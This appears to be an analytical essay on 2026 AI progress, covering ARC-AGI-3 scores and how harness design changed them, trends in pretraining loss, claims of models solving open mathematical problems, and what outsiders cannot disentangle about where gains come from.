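The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Because the baseline excludes people who failed the level, 100% is well above what a typical person would score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

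ARC Prize gives every company's model the same basic setup, and under these conditions scores rose as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-5.5 is missing from the table because it scored only 0.43%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Yet OpenAI had reported that it scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Either its skill was quite specific to static puzzles, or the games required something else that it lacked. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better. According to notes from ARC Prize shared by szatkus (2026) in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it understood the games in terms of objects and systems and got through early levels before committing to a wrong sub-goal.

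### The same model with two harnesses

The *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model the state of the board, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the past remains in the model's input. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this setup had made its models look worse than they were. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The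 Decoder reported.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed. In these results, effort is the setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
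| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this result, but its title overstates the harness's role. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and only lets the model keep what it has worked out. With much the same features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 38.3%, and that was on public games that seem to have been easier for it than the hidden ones. Astra therefore needed both the harness and abilities that Sol lacked.

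OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so the Standard harness tests them in conditions they weren't trained for. People who play the games also remember their plans from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter therefore seems better for comparing Astra with people, and the Standard harness for comparing it with other companies' models. The widely quoted scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol come from different harnesses.

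The results also complicate the case for inference-time compute. More reasoning usually helped with the Standard harness, but it made almost no difference when the model retained its earlier work. Longer reasoning may have helped under the Standard harness partly because it let the model rediscover things it had already found. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without reasoning it worked through more of the problem in its notes, which the Standard harness kept.

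Once it could remember, Astra learned the games quickly. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won. Astra also developed a compact notation for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for tu93, added rules for combat and patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

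This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Byrnes's claim that models with fixed weights can't form new concepts. But mazes and patrols are familiar ideas, even if each game combines them in a new way. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Better predictors are not always bigger ones

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 differs from the earlier ones because OpenAI's base models were improving quickly at the same time. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss fell by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast as before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

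Pachocki thinks that training a predictor produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mostly put it to use. The 2026 results fit this view better than the 2025 results do, but they also fit other views, because measuring base models can't show how much RL added afterwards.

A lower loss doesn't have to come from scale, either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that plot, we can estimate the compute only by assuming a value for the entropy of the code, the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. At the rate in Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla formula, OpenAI would have needed about 13 times the compute to go from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 purely by scaling if the entropy is 0.5, and about 125 times if it is 0.65. Either increase is conceivable over three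 years, and so is a much smaller one combined with better data and architecture.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, which covers both method and scale. The explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) is more specific. It is that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the computing power it had built up. If so, the sudden drop in loss was partly a delayed result of earlier work and is a poor guide to how fast the loss will fall next.

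A model that predicts text better isn't necessarily a better assistant either. The base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model as of December 2026, had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2's. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but we would expect it if post-training determines much of a model's usefulness.

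### Open problems in mathematics

The answer to an unsolved mathematical problem can't leak into training data, as the answer to a puzzle in principle could, because nobody knows it yet. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several such problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. According to this conjecture, if a network of points and links stays connected when any single link is cut, it has a collection of loops that uses each link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can do original mathematics can still do badly on simple games when the setup is unsuitable.

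Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Important results then began to arrive one after another. The timing supports his view that prediction matters most, but the new model may also have had better RL or more time to think.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

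A collection of successes, however large, doesn't show how often a model fails. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set is more informative because it fixes the problems in advance. AI solved two of its 68 open problems in a run with a fixed budget. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which contains very difficult problems with known answers. OpenAI's manuscripts may reflect a better model, a larger budget or a more favourable choice of problems, and only the first would be evidence about how to train models.

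### What outsiders cannot separate

OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed. It also doesn't disclose which base model each reasoning model was built on, so AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives only a best guess. Even the first reasoning models don't allow a clean comparison, because, as Epoch points out, heavier RL, more inference-time compute and written reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

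Test-specific training is just as hard to measure. ARC Prize keeps the scored games hidden so that companies can't memorise them, but 25 public games show what the hidden ones are like. A developer could create thousands of similar games and train a model on them with RL. The improvement would be real, but the model's score would be much less impressive than the same score from a model that had never practised on anything similar.

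OpenAI could answer most of these questions with an experiment. It could train one copy of a 2023 base model and one copy of Astra's base model with the RL of 2024, and another copy of each with the RL of 2026, leaving puzzles like ARC's out of the training. It could then test all four models with the same harness and inference budget. If the old base model did well after the new RL, most of the gains would have come from method. If the new base model did well even with the old RL, most would have come from better prediction, and OpenAI would still have to reveal how much of that came from compute. The most likely result is probably that only the new base model with the new RL does well, because RL needs a predictor that already makes some good attempts. In that case there would be no meaningful way to divide the gains between prediction and RL.
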